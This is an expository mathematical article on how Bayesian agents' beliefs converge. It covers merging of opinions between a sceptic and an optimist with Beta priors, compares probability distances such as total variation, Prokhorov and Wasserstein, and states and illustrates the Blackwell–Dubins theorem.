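# Convergence of Bayesian beliefs about an unknown environment: merging of opinions, Prokhorov distance and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

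## What does it mean for a Bayesian's beliefs to converge?

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution and updates it by conditioning on what it observes. The theory of convergence studies what happens to these beliefs as observations continue indefinitely. Sometimes the agent becomes nearly certain of the truth, and sometimes its predictions become good even though it never learns what process generates the observations. Two agents who began with very different beliefs can also come to make the same predictions, whether or not those predictions are right. Most of the classical theorems date from the 1940s to the 1960s. Statisticians and economists use them as tools, while philosophers debate whether they rescue a theory of rational belief that lets people start from almost any opinion.

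### The set-up

An agent watches a stream of observations $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$, which here will nearly always be coin tosses. The history up to time $n$ is the finite list $x^n = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. The agent assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of infinite sequences of observations. The first three tosses determine whether the event "the third toss lands heads" occurs, but no finite history determines whether "heads make up 65% of the tosses in the long run" does. Much of the subject concerns events of this second kind.

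An environment is a probability measure on these sequences. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a family of candidates $P_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. For a coin with independent tosses the parameter is the bias $p$, the probability of heads. The prior $\pi$ is the agent's distribution over the parameter before any data, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

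$$\pi(\theta \mid x^n) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\, P_\theta(x^n).$$

In *Theory of Probability*, Harold Jeffreys expressed Bayes' theorem as a rule that the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the observations given the hypothesis.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through the smallest interesting case. The parameter is either A or B. Each period brings a signal, $a$ or $b$, that matches the parameter with probability $q > 1/2$. If the prior probability of A is $r$, then after $m$ more $a$-signals than $b$-signals the posterior probability of A is

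$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-r}{r}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{m}}.$$

The posterior depends on the signals only through the surplus $m$. For example, if an agent starts at $r = 0.1$ and each signal is right with probability 2/3, then thirty signals, twenty of them $a$, give a surplus of ten and a posterior of about 0.99. If A is true, the surplus grows without limit, so the posterior goes to 1 from any starting point except $r = 0$.

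Beliefs about the parameter also imply beliefs about the observations. Averaging the candidate environments with the prior as weights gives the predictive measure:

$$P(E) = \int P_\theta(E)\, \pi(d\theta) \quad \text{for every event } E.$$

The agent's forecast at time $n$ is this predictive measure conditioned on the history, which equals the average of the candidates' own forecasts weighted by the posterior. The parameter belief and the predictive measure can behave differently.

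### A sceptic and an optimist

The running example comes from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with code. Two agents watch tosses of the same coin. Each has a Beta prior over the probability $p$ of heads, a distribution on [0, 1] with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The sceptic starts from Beta(1, 8) and the optimist from Beta(8, 1), so their first forecasts of heads are 1/9 and 8/9.

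Beta priors are popular because updating them only requires counting heads and tails. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) becomes Beta($\alpha + k$, $\beta + n - k$), and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is $(\alpha + k)/(\alpha + \beta + n)$. If 65% of the tosses land heads, the forecasts are as follows.

| Tosses | Heads | Sceptic's forecast | Optimist's forecast | Gap |
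|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 13 | 14/29 ≈ 0.48 | 21/29 ≈ 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 65 | 66/109 ≈ 0.61 | 73/109 ≈ 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 651/1009 ≈ 0.645 | 658/1009 ≈ 0.652 | 0.007 |

The sceptic's beliefs have changed a lot here, since it initially assigned a probability of $0.35^8$, about 1 in 4,400, to a bias of 0.65 or more.

The tosses are independent given the bias, but averaging over the bias makes them dependent in the predictive measure. For the sceptic, the probability of two heads in a row is $1/9 \times 2/10 = 1/45$, well above $1/9 \times 1/9 = 1/81$, because a first head raises the probability of a second from $1/9$ to $2/10$. If the tosses were independent in an agent's predictive measure, the agent would learn nothing about later tosses from earlier ones.

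### What an agent rules out

The events to which an agent gives probability zero strongly affect which theorems apply to it, and the field has a few terms for this.

The *support* of a prior is the set of parameter values for which every surrounding interval, however small, has positive probability. The support of the sceptic's prior includes 0.65, even though the sceptic thinks biases near 0.65 are very unlikely.

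A *point mass* puts all the probability on one value. An agent certain that $p = 0.30$ will still forecast 0.30 after a hundred heads in a row. Savage (1972) pointed out in *Foundations of Statistics* that, for coin-like sequences, any set of values with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the evidence. He also noted that only a point-mass prior makes past tosses irrelevant to future ones.

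One agent's probability measure is *absolutely continuous* with respect to another's if every event with probability zero under the second also has probability zero under the first. Suppose Clara is certain that a coin has two heads, while Dev gives probability one half to that and one half to the coin being fair. Every event with probability zero for Dev also has probability zero for Clara, so Clara's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to Dev's. Dev's is not absolutely continuous with respect to Clara's, because "some toss lands tails" has probability zero for Clara and one half for Dev. The relation holds in both directions between the sceptic and the optimist, since both prior densities are positive everywhere strictly between 0 and 1.

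Two measures disagree as completely as possible when they are *mutually singular*, meaning that some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. In QuantEcon's example, two agents have point-mass priors at 0.30 and 0.75 on the probability of heads. The first agent assigns probability one to the event that heads make up 30% of the tosses in the long run, and the second assigns it probability zero. Both give positive probability to every finite history, so no finite amount of data could strictly refute either agent.

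*Almost surely* means with probability one under some measure, so the measure has to be named. If a coin has bias 0.65, the frequency of heads tends to 0.65 almost surely under the coin's own measure. Under the sceptic's predictive measure this event has probability zero, because a continuous prior gives no weight to any single bias. A result that holds almost surely under the sceptic's measure may therefore fail for this particular coin. This dependence on the measure is easy to miss, and it underlies several of the disputes about convergence.

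Probability zero is also not the same as impossibility. Jeffreys illustrated this with a series of coin tosses that starts with one head, then one tail, two heads, four tails and eight heads, with each block after the first as long as everything before it. The frequency of heads swings between about a third and two thirds forever. A fair coin produces such a series with probability zero, but the conditions of random tossing allow every result in it.

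Finally, a *martingale* is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. The sceptic's forecast, now 1/9, is a martingale under the sceptic's own beliefs. A head, which the sceptic expects with probability 1/9, would raise the forecast to 2/10, and a tail would lower it to 1/10. The average is $1/9 \times 2/10 + 8/9 \times 1/10 = 1/9$, so the sceptic expects its forecast to change, but by zero on average. Whether a sequence is a martingale, too, depends on the measure. If the coin's bias is 0.65, the expected next forecast is 0.165, so an observer who knew the bias would expect the sceptic's forecast to rise. Bounded martingales converge almost surely. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) explains that the mathematician Joseph Doob's methods use this fact to show that an agent's running estimate of the parameter has a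 limit.

### Learning, forecasting and agreeing

"The agent's beliefs converge" can mean that the posterior concentrates on the true parameter, which statisticians call consistency. It can mean that the agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities. Or it can mean that two agents' forecasts approach each other, which is merging. All three seem to happen at once in the table above, which is probably why people confuse them.

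An agent can forecast well without learning the parameter. Suppose the unknown parameter is which of two mints struck a coin, and both mints make fair coins. The agent correctly forecasts heads with probability 1/2 from the first toss, but its belief about the mint never changes. Liang excludes such cases by assuming identifiability, which means that different parameter values produce different distributions of signals.

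Learning the parameter doesn't make every forecast right. As the sceptic watches a coin of bias 0.65, its posterior concentrates around 0.65 and its forecast for the next toss tends to 0.65. But the sceptic gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency is *exactly* 0.65, which has true probability 1. It still gives 0 after a million tosses, because its posterior is always spread over a continuum of values. So the largest gap between the sceptic's probabilities and the true ones, over all events in the infinite future, stays at 1, as QuantEcon shows. How much this matters is debatable. Jeffreys thought results about limiting frequencies had little practical importance, because nobody ever has to count an infinite series. The sceptic's failure doesn't affect someone who cares only about the next toss, or the next thousand.

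Agents can also agree with each other without being right or settling on a fixed forecast. Two agents who are both certain that $p = 0.30$ agree perfectly about a coin of bias 0.75, but their forecasts are both off by 0.45 on every toss. The gap between the sceptic's and the optimist's next-toss forecasts is $7/(n+9)$ whatever the tosses turn out to be. Their forecasts therefore converge to each other even on Jeffreys's swinging series, where they keep drifting up and down together because the series has no fixed frequency. On the coin of bias 0.65, the sceptic and the optimist even come to agree about every future event, including the one they both get wrong, as well as the next toss.

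If two agents' forecasts both approach the truth by some measure of distance, they also approach each other by that measure, because the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances from the truth. The choice of distance matters because a forecast of the next toss and a forecast of the whole future can behave quite differently on the same data.

### From Jeffreys to Blackwell and Dubins

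Consistency is the oldest of these ideas. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) traces the first consistency result back to Laplace. The idea that *disagreement* should fade is usually credited to Jeffreys, who wrote in *Nature* in 1938 that scientific disagreements tend to disappear as new data accumulate. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2024) uses the line as an epigraph. The claim was not a theorem, and in *Theory of Probability* Jeffreys used it mainly to argue against solipsism. He took the fact that disagreements tend to fade when people exchange data, or when more data come in, as evidence that other people's minds work much like one's own.

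Jeffreys did have a small mathematical result that comes closer to the later theorems. Suppose a hypothesis has prior probability $r$ and its consequences come true one after another. Each success divides the probability of the hypothesis by the probability the agent had given to that success. Since no probability can exceed 1, the product of these forecasts can never drop below $r$. With $r = 0.01$, the agent can have given a probability under 0.9 to at most 43 of the successes, however many there are. Beyond some point it must expect the next success with near certainty, *whether or not the hypothesis is true*. The forecasts therefore converge without the agent having to learn the truth. The statistician Philip Dawid later named a result of his own about next-step forecasts "Jeffreys's law", though, as Vovk records, Dawid admitted that this stretched what Jeffreys had meant.

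In work published in 1937, Bruno de Finetti analysed the unknown parameter by considering a person for whom the probability of a run of tosses depends only on how many heads it contains, not on their order. This person's forecasts are exactly those of someone with a prior over the bias of a coin, so talk of an "unknown bias" can describe the person's own opinions without assuming a second, physical kind of probability. Savage took up this analysis in his 1954 book and called the general outlook "personalistic". *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes his axioms as a culmination of the subjective theory.

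The personalistic theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent. Savage's example is a person who finds all 32 outcomes of five tosses equally likely, but also thinks four or more heads likelier than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions are inconsistent, since the first implies probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32 for the two events. But the theory doesn't determine which opinion to drop, and two people who are each consistent may disagree about nearly everything. Savage's partial explanation of why scientists should ever agree was an "approach to certainty". A person who treats the tosses as those of a coin with unknown bias is very sure, according to their own prior, that after enough tosses nearly all of their probability will lie close to the true bias.

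Doob had already published a far more general result of this type in 1949, which guarantees consistency for all parameter values outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) describes his justification as barely an outline and supplies the full proof. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins turned from one agent's beliefs about a parameter to two agents' forecasts. They showed that if agent A's probability measure is absolutely continuous with respect to agent B's, their forecasts of the entire future converge to each other almost surely under A's measure. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) summarized this as the claim that rational agents who are not too opinionated will agree given enough common data. "Not too opinionated" is a fair gloss on absolute continuity, but the summary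 omits that the convergence is almost sure under one particular agent's measure. Blackwell and Dubins were both Bayesians, and Vovk argues that on a Bayesian reading the theorem describes what one of the two forecasters *believes* will happen to their disagreement.

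## How is the distance between two beliefs measured?

Blackwell and Dubins stated their theorem in total variation distance, while theorems about consistency use a weaker distance. The same posterior can be close to the truth in the weaker distance and as far away as possible in total variation, so a claim that an agent's belief converges is unclear unless it specifies the distance. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten distances, five of which are enough for this subject.

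Throughout, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are two probability measures on the same set of outcomes. The outcomes are coin biases when we compare beliefs about the parameter, and sequences of tosses when we compare forecasts.

### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest disagreement over any single event:

$$d_{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_A |\mu(A)-\nu(A)|.$$

For one toss, the sceptic's opening forecast of 1/9 and the optimist's of 8/9 are 7/9 apart. Some authors define the distance to be twice as large, so it runs from 0 to 2.

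If two agents are within 0.01 of each other in total variation, their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.01. Their expected values for any bet with a payoff between 0 and 1 also differ by at most 0.01. The distance also limits how well an observer can tell the two measures apart. If a fair coin decides which measure generates an outcome, the observer's best guess after seeing the outcome is right with probability $(1+d_{TV})/2$. For the sceptic and the optimist on one toss, this probability is 8/9.

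Total variation can also be defined using couplings, which will be useful below. A *coupling* of $\mu$ and $\nu$ is a procedure for drawing two outcomes together, $X$ and $Y$, so that $X$ alone has distribution $\mu$ and $Y$ alone has distribution $\nu$. The two draws can depend on each other in any way. Total variation is the smallest probability of $X \neq Y$ that any coupling achieves. For the two opening forecasts, one coupling draws a single uniform random number between 0 and 1 and makes the sceptic's toss heads if the number is below 1/9 and the optimist's heads if it is below 8/9. The tosses then differ with probability 7/9, which is the smallest possible probability.

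Neither definition depends on how near two outcomes are to each other. An agent certain that the bias is 0.65 and an agent certain that it is 0.66 are at total variation 1, because the event "the bias is exactly 0.65" has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second. They would be no further apart if the second agent were certain of 0.05. Janson (2020), in *Probability Distances*, notes that the distance equals 1 exactly when the two measures are mutually singular. A distribution on a finite list of values is therefore at distance 1 from every continuous distribution, however fine the list. Jerrum (2018), in *On the approximation of one Markov chain by another*, discusses this problem in computer simulations, where a program that stores numbers to finite precision stays at total variation 1 from the continuous process it imitates, even when the imitation is excellent.

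### Hellinger distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Two other measures compare probabilities outcome by outcome. Write $f$ and $g$ for the probabilities (or densities) that $\mu$ and $\nu$ give to each outcome. The Hellinger distance is

$$H(\mu,\nu) = \left[\int (\sqrt f-\sqrt g)^2\right]^{1/2} = \left[2\left(1-\int\sqrt{fg}\right)\right]^{1/2}.$$

On this scale the Hellinger distance runs from 0 to $\sqrt 2$, though Janson divides by $\sqrt 2$ to make the maximum 1. It is small when the total variation distance is small, and vice versa, because $H^2/2 \le d_{TV} \le H$. It is useful because it is easy to compute for independent observations, since the integral $\int\sqrt{fg}$ for a series of tosses is the product of the integrals for the single tosses. For one toss of a coin with bias 0.5 and one with bias 0.65, the integral is about 0.988. For a hundred tosses it is about 0.31, so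 the total variation distance is 0.69 or more. For a thousand it is below 0.00001 and the total variation distance is above 0.99999, so the two distributions over sequences barely overlap, even though the coins are hard to tell apart on one toss.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the expected log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$D(\mu\,\|\,\nu) = \int f\log\frac{f}{g}.$$

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the outcomes follow $\mu$, the divergence $D(\mu\|\nu)$ is the average score lost by forecasting with $\nu$ instead of $\mu$.

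The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Clara, who is certain the coin has two heads, gives probability 1 to an endless run of heads, and Dev, who thinks the coin may be fair, gives it 1/2. The divergence from Clara to Dev over the whole future is therefore $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. From Dev to Clara it is infinite, because Dev gives tails positive probability and Clara gives them none. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, fix the order by convention, requiring the first measure to be absolutely continuous with respect to the second.

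The divergence over the first $n$ tosses is the sum of the expected divergences between the successive next-toss forecasts. If the true bias is 0.65 and the agent always forecasts 0.5, each toss adds about 0.046, and the total grows without limit. The total divergence from Clara to Dev never exceeds $\log 2$. The first toss contributes $\log(4/3) \approx 0.29$, and later contributions must shrink towards zero, so if Clara is right, Dev's next-toss forecasts must approach hers.

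Neither measure depends on how close points are to each other. For example, the point masses at 0.65 and 0.66 are at Hellinger distance $\sqrt 2$, the maximum, and their divergence is infinite in both directions.

### The Prokhorov distance

A distance between beliefs can treat 0.65 and 0.66 as close only if it starts from a distance $d(x,y)$ between outcomes. For coin biases, this is $|x-y|$. The mathematician Yuri Prokhorov introduced his distance in 1956, generalizing one that Paul Lévy had defined for the real line.

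Take any set $B$ of outcomes and widen it by $e$, adding every outcome within $e$ of a member of $B$. Call the result $B^e$. Widening the interval [0.60, 0.70] by 0.01 gives [0.59, 0.71], and widening the single value 0.65 gives [0.64, 0.66]. Now check whether

$$\mu(B) \le \nu(B^e) + e \quad\text{for every set } B.$$

The Prokhorov distance $d_P(\mu,\nu)$ is the smallest $e$ for which this holds (strictly, the greatest lower bound of such values). *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) remarks that the widening makes it very different from total variation, although the definitions look much alike at first sight.

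For the point masses at 0.65 and 0.66, the inequality is hardest to satisfy when $B = \{0.65\}$, which has probability 1 under the first. If $e$ is at least 0.01, the widened set contains 0.66, so it has probability 1 under the second and the inequality holds. If $e$ is smaller, the widened set does not contain 0.66, so the inequality becomes $1 \le e$, which is false. The Prokhorov distance is therefore 0.01, while the total variation distance is 1.

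As Jerrum explains, the first appearance of $e$ limits variation in position and the second limits variation in probability. Suppose the second agent, instead of being certain that the bias is 0.66, gives that value probability 0.95 and gives a bias of 0.10 the other 0.05. Widening by 0.01 still reaches 0.66, but it leaves 5% of the probability unaccounted for, so the distance rises to 0.05. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that a measure is close to $\mu$ in this sense exactly when one can reach it from $\mu$ by first shifting all the probability a short way and then moving a small fraction of it anywhere.

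Because the same number $e$ sets both the widening and the allowed difference in probability, the Prokhorov distance depends on the units. With the biases in percentage points, the point masses sit at 65 and 66, and the distance between them is 1 instead of 0.01. Changing units doesn't affect whether a sequence of distances goes to zero, so this doesn't matter for convergence theorems. Jerrum, who needs error bounds, widens by $\lambda e$ instead and chooses $\lambda$ to suit the problem. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no widening, and the distance is total variation.

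The inequality bounds $\mu$ in terms of $\nu$, but it also implies the same bound with $\mu$ and $\nu$ swapped. To bound $\nu(A)$, we apply the inequality to the set $B$ of outcomes outside $A^e$. No member of $A$ is within $e$ of $B$, so $\nu(A) \le 1 - \nu(B^e) \le 1 - \mu(B) + e = \mu(A^e) + e$.

**Strassen's reading.** The Prokhorov distance has a coupling definition too. It is the smallest $e$ for which some coupling satisfies

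$$\Pr\big(d(X,Y) > e\big) \le e.$$

In other words, one can draw $X$ from $\mu$ and $Y$ from $\nu$ together so that they land within $e$ of each other, except with probability at most $e$. Such a coupling guarantees that $\mu(B) \le \nu(B^e) + e$, because outside those exceptions $Y$ lands in $B^e$ whenever $X$ lands in $B$. It is harder to show the converse, that a suitable coupling exists whenever this inequality holds for every $B$. Strassen (1965) proved this for complete separable metric spaces in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*. Total variation is also a minimum over couplings, but it counts any difference between $X$ and $Y$, however small.

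**Weak convergence.** A sequence of measures $\mu_n$ converges weakly to $\mu$ if $\int f\,d\mu_n \to \int f\,d\mu$ for every bounded continuous function $f$. One can think of $f$ as a bet on the bias whose payoff has no sudden jumps. A bet that pays only if the bias is exactly 0.65 doesn't qualify, and this is the bet that separates the point masses at 0.65 and 0.66 in total variation. On any separable metric space, the Prokhorov distance goes to zero exactly when the measures converge weakly. (A space is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do in [0, 1].)

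When the limit is a point mass at $c$, weak convergence means that the probability of every neighbourhood of $c$ tends to 1. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, use this kind of convergence to define consistency and call it "weak-star". They point out that it is about the least demanding natural choice, which makes it fairly easy for a posterior to be consistent. The "weak" in weak merging is unrelated and refers to how far ahead the agents forecast.

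### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest *average* distance between the two draws in a coupling:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \inf\, \mathbb{E}\,[d(X,Y)].$$

If each measure is a pile of sand, $W_1$ is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance moved. On the real line, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The point masses at 0.65 and 0.66 are 0.01 apart in $W_1$, and the agent with 5% on a bias of 0.10 is $0.95\times 0.01 + 0.05\times 0.55 = 0.037$ from the point mass at 0.65. If the stray 5% sat at 0.30 instead, $W_1$ would fall to 0.027 because that mass would have less far to move, while the Prokhorov distance would still be 0.05.

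For any quantity that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected values under the two beliefs differ by at most $W_1$. In particular, the means differ by at most $W_1$. For the sceptic and the optimist, the difference between the means equals $W_1$. This is because the optimist's posterior always leans towards higher biases, so the way to turn the sceptic's posterior into the optimist's with the least movement is to move probability only upwards. The difference is $7/(n+9)$, the same as the gap between their next-toss forecasts.

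That gap shrinks steadily, but disagreement can also grow before it shrinks. *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures* (2023) uses a Wasserstein distance to study how fast two Bayesians' opinions merge in a richer model. The distance eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but it can grow first if the two share a best guess and hold it with different confidence. In the computed examples, one component of the distance peaked after roughly 34 observations, or after 64 when the second agent was ten times as confident. Similarly, two agents with priors Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) for a coin both first forecast a 0.5 chance of heads, but after 65 heads in 100 tosses they forecast 0.65 and 0.58.

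### Which distance bounds which

The main inequalities are

$$d_P \le d_{TV}, \qquad d_P^2 \le W_1, \qquad 2\,d_{TV}^2 \le D.$$

The first holds because widening a set cannot lower its probability, so if $\mu(B)$ exceeds $\nu(B)$ by at most $e$, it also exceeds $\nu(B^e)$ by at most $e$.

Gibbs and Su prove the second bound with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ exceeds $e$ with probability at most $m/e$. They take the coupling with the smallest average distance $W_1$ and set $e = \sqrt{W_1}$. The two draws are then more than $e$ apart with probability at most $W_1/e = e$, so by Strassen's theorem the Prokhorov distance is at most $e = \sqrt{W_1}$.

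The third is Pinsker's inequality, with natural logarithms in $D$. It uses the average loss in log score to give a single bound on the error in every event's probability. For example, if the average loss from forecasting with $\nu$ is 0.02, no event's probability is off by more than 0.1.

The first and third have no general converse. The point masses at 0.65 and 0.66 show that a small Prokhorov distance, or a small $W_1$, implies nothing about total variation. The divergence can be infinite even when total variation is tiny, for example when one agent gives probability zero to something the other gives probability 0.001. Even when the divergence is finite, total variation doesn't determine it. In an example from Gibbs and Su with ten possible outcomes, one measure puts 0.6 on a single outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and another puts 0.2 on each of the same five. Both are at total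 variation 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their divergences from it are 1.08 and 0.69.

The second inequality has a converse when no two outcomes are more than $L$ apart, namely $W_1 \le (L+1)\,d_P$. For coin biases, $W_1$ is therefore at most twice the Prokhorov distance, and the two go to zero together. Without a limit on the distance between outcomes, the converse fails. For example, if a belief puts probability $1/n$ on the number $n$ and the rest on 0, its Prokhorov distance to the point mass at 0 falls to zero as $n$ grows, but its $W_1$ distance is always $n \times 1/n = 1$. According to Janson, convergence in $W_1$ on an unbounded space is weak convergence together with convergence of the average distance from some fixed point.

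### A posterior closing in on 0.65

Suppose an agent with a continuous prior watches tosses of a coin of bias 0.65. After $n$ tosses, its posterior is roughly normal. For simplicity, we assume the posterior is centred exactly on the true bias, with standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/n}$. It should approach the point mass at 0.65.

The total variation distance between them stays at 1, since a continuous posterior never gives the single value 0.65 any probability.

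For the Prokhorov distance, Strassen's reading makes the calculation short. There is only one way to couple a posterior with a constant, so the distance is the smallest $e$ such that the posterior puts probability at most $e$ outside the interval from $0.65-e$ to $0.65+e$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, this $e$ solves

$$2\left(1-\Phi(e/\sigma)\right) = e.$$

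At $n=100$, $\sigma$ is 0.0477. The outside probability is 0.093 for $e=0.080$, which is more than $e$, and 0.082 for $e=0.083$, which is just below $e$, so the solution is about 0.083. At $n=1000$, $\sigma$ is 0.0151. The outside probability is 0.034 for $e=0.032$ and 0.029 for $e=0.033$, so the solution is about 0.032.

| Tosses | Standard deviation | Total variation | Prokhorov | Wasserstein-1 |
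|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

With ten times as much data, $W_1$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, but the Prokhorov distance shrinks by a factor of only about 2.6. It shrinks more slowly because a smaller $e$ allows less probability outside the interval, so the interval has to cover more standard deviations (1.7 at a hundred tosses and 2.5 at ten thousand). For a closely related metric, *Consistency of the posterior distribution in generalised linear inverse problems* attributes the slower decrease to a logarithmic factor that is unavoidable for Gaussian distributions.

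Real posteriors are not centred on the truth. If the sceptic sees 65 heads in 100 tosses, its posterior has mean 0.61 and is at a Prokhorov distance of about 0.10 from the point mass at 0.65. The observed frequency is random, so the distance is random too. *Consistency and efficiency of Bayesian estimators in generalised linear inverse problems* (2011) therefore requires the Prokhorov distance to be small with high probability over the data. *Consistency of the posterior distribution in generalised linear inverse problems* (2012) notes that this requirement is weaker than almost sure convergence.

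Total variation is therefore unsuitable for measuring whether a belief about a parameter is approaching the truth, unless the prior has a point mass on the true value. It works well enough for comparing two continuous posteriors, where it measures something about forecasts.

### Forecasts of an infinite future

For a single coin toss, the choice of distance hardly matters. If heads and tails count as one unit apart, total variation, Prokhorov and $W_1$ all equal the difference between the probabilities the two beliefs assign to heads. The choice starts to matter as the horizon grows. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines a $k$-step distance as the largest difference between the probabilities the two beliefs assign to any event that the next $k$ observations determine. This distance never decreases as $k$ grows, because a longer horizon includes more events,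 and its limit is the total variation distance over the entire future.

That limit can be far above the one-step value. For the sceptic and the optimist, it equals the total variation distance between their posteriors over the bias. Each agent's probability for a future event is the event's probability given the bias, averaged over that agent's posterior, so the two agents' probabilities can't differ by more than this distance. An event about the long-run frequency of heads attains the bound. The figures below assume that 65% of the tosses land heads.

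| Tosses seen | Distance on the next toss | Distance on the entire future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.18 |

After a hundred tosses, the two agents nearly agree about the next one. But the sceptic puts the probability that the long-run frequency exceeds 0.64 at about 0.23, and the optimist puts it at about 0.75.

The Prokhorov distance can also be applied to whole sequences, once there is a distance between sequences. The usual choice gives less weight to later tosses by putting two sequences that agree on exactly their first $k$ tosses at distance $2^{-k}$. Widening a set of sequences by $2^{-k}$ then adds every sequence that matches some member on the first $k$ tosses, so the widened set is an event that the first $k$ tosses decide. If two forecasts are within $2^{-k}$ of each other on all $k$-toss events, their Prokhorov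 distance is therefore at most $2^{-k}$. Conversely, widening by less than $2^{-(k-1)}$ leaves every $k$-toss event unchanged, so a Prokhorov distance below that value is an upper bound on how much the forecasts differ on any $k$-toss event. The Prokhorov distance therefore goes to zero exactly when the $k$-step distance goes to zero for each fixed $k$.

The agents who are certain of 0.65 and of 0.66 expect different long-run frequencies, so the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1. Their probabilities for any event in the next six tosses differ by at most 0.020. Because 0.020 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, it is also the Prokhorov distance between their forecasts of the whole future.

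Long-run frequencies do not affect the Prokhorov distance. Any finite run of tosses can continue so that the long-run frequency of heads is 0.65. Widening the event "the long-run frequency is exactly 0.65" by any positive amount therefore produces the set of all sequences, and the Prokhorov inequality holds trivially for that event. This event keeps the sceptic at total variation distance 1 from the truth, so the sceptic's forecasts of the whole future do converge to the truth in Prokhorov distance.

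## What does the Blackwell–Dubins theorem say, and why is it true?

After a thousand tosses with 65% heads, the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts of the entire future are 0.18 apart in total variation, down from 0.99 at the start. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives a general condition under which such distances go to zero. Huttegger and colleagues call it arguably the best-known theorem on merging opinions. Its conclusion is unusually strong because the agents come to agree about all future events simultaneously, including those that no finite number of observations can settle.

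### The statement

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two agents' probability measures on infinite sequences of observations. Both agents see the same history $x^n$ and condition on it. The distance between their forecasts of everything still to come is

$$d_n = \sup_A \big|P(A \mid x^n) - Q(A \mid x^n)\big|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events.

> **Theorem (Blackwell and Dubins, 1962).** If $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, then $d_n \to 0$ $Q$-almost surely.

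For example, Clara from the first section, whose measure is $Q$, is certain that the coin has two heads. Dev, whose measure is $P$, thinks the coin has two heads with probability one half and is otherwise fair. After $n$ heads in a row, Dev's probability that the coin is fair is $1/(2^n+1)$. The two disagree most about the event "every toss lands heads", which has probability 1 for Clara and $1 - 1/(2^n+1)$ for Dev. So $d_n = 1/(2^n+1)$, which is 1/2 before the first toss, 1/3 after one head and less than 0.001 after ten.

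*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) distinguishes two readings of the theorem, which share the same mathematics. If $P$ and $Q$ are both opinions, the theorem is about consensus. If $Q$ is the process that generates the data and $P$ is an agent's belief, it is about accuracy, because the agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, uses the second reading. The agent has a finite or countable list of candidate environments and gives each a positive prior weight. If the truth is on the list, any event with positive true probability also has positive probability for the agent, so the theorem applies. This holds for almost any candidates, including ones whose observations depend on each other, whose behaviour changes over time, or which are impossible to tell apart. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric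 General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which concerns infinitely many birds although an observer sees only finitely many. If the true environment produces only black ravens, and the agent gave that environment a positive prior weight, the agent's probability that no raven of another colour will ever appear tends to 1.

### Conditioning on the past

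The theorem assumes that each agent has a forecast given the history. For coin tosses, the forecast $P(A \mid x^n)$ is the probability that $A$ and the history both occur, divided by the probability of the history. But if the observations are temperatures on a continuous scale, every exact history has probability zero, so the ratio is 0/0.

The remedy is a *regular conditional distribution*. This is a rule that assigns a probability measure on the future to every history, depends on the history in a measurable way, and gives back the original measure when one averages over histories. Blackwell and Dubins called a measure "predictive" if it has such a rule for every $n$, and they assumed that $P$ is predictive. (This sense is unrelated to the term "predictive measure".)

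The assumption rarely matters in practice. QuantEcon states the theorem for observations in a *standard Borel space*, where regular conditional distributions always exist. Coin tosses, real numbers and lists of real numbers qualify. Counterexamples need unusual collections of events. For instance, one can record a random number twice and count more sets as events for one record than for the other.

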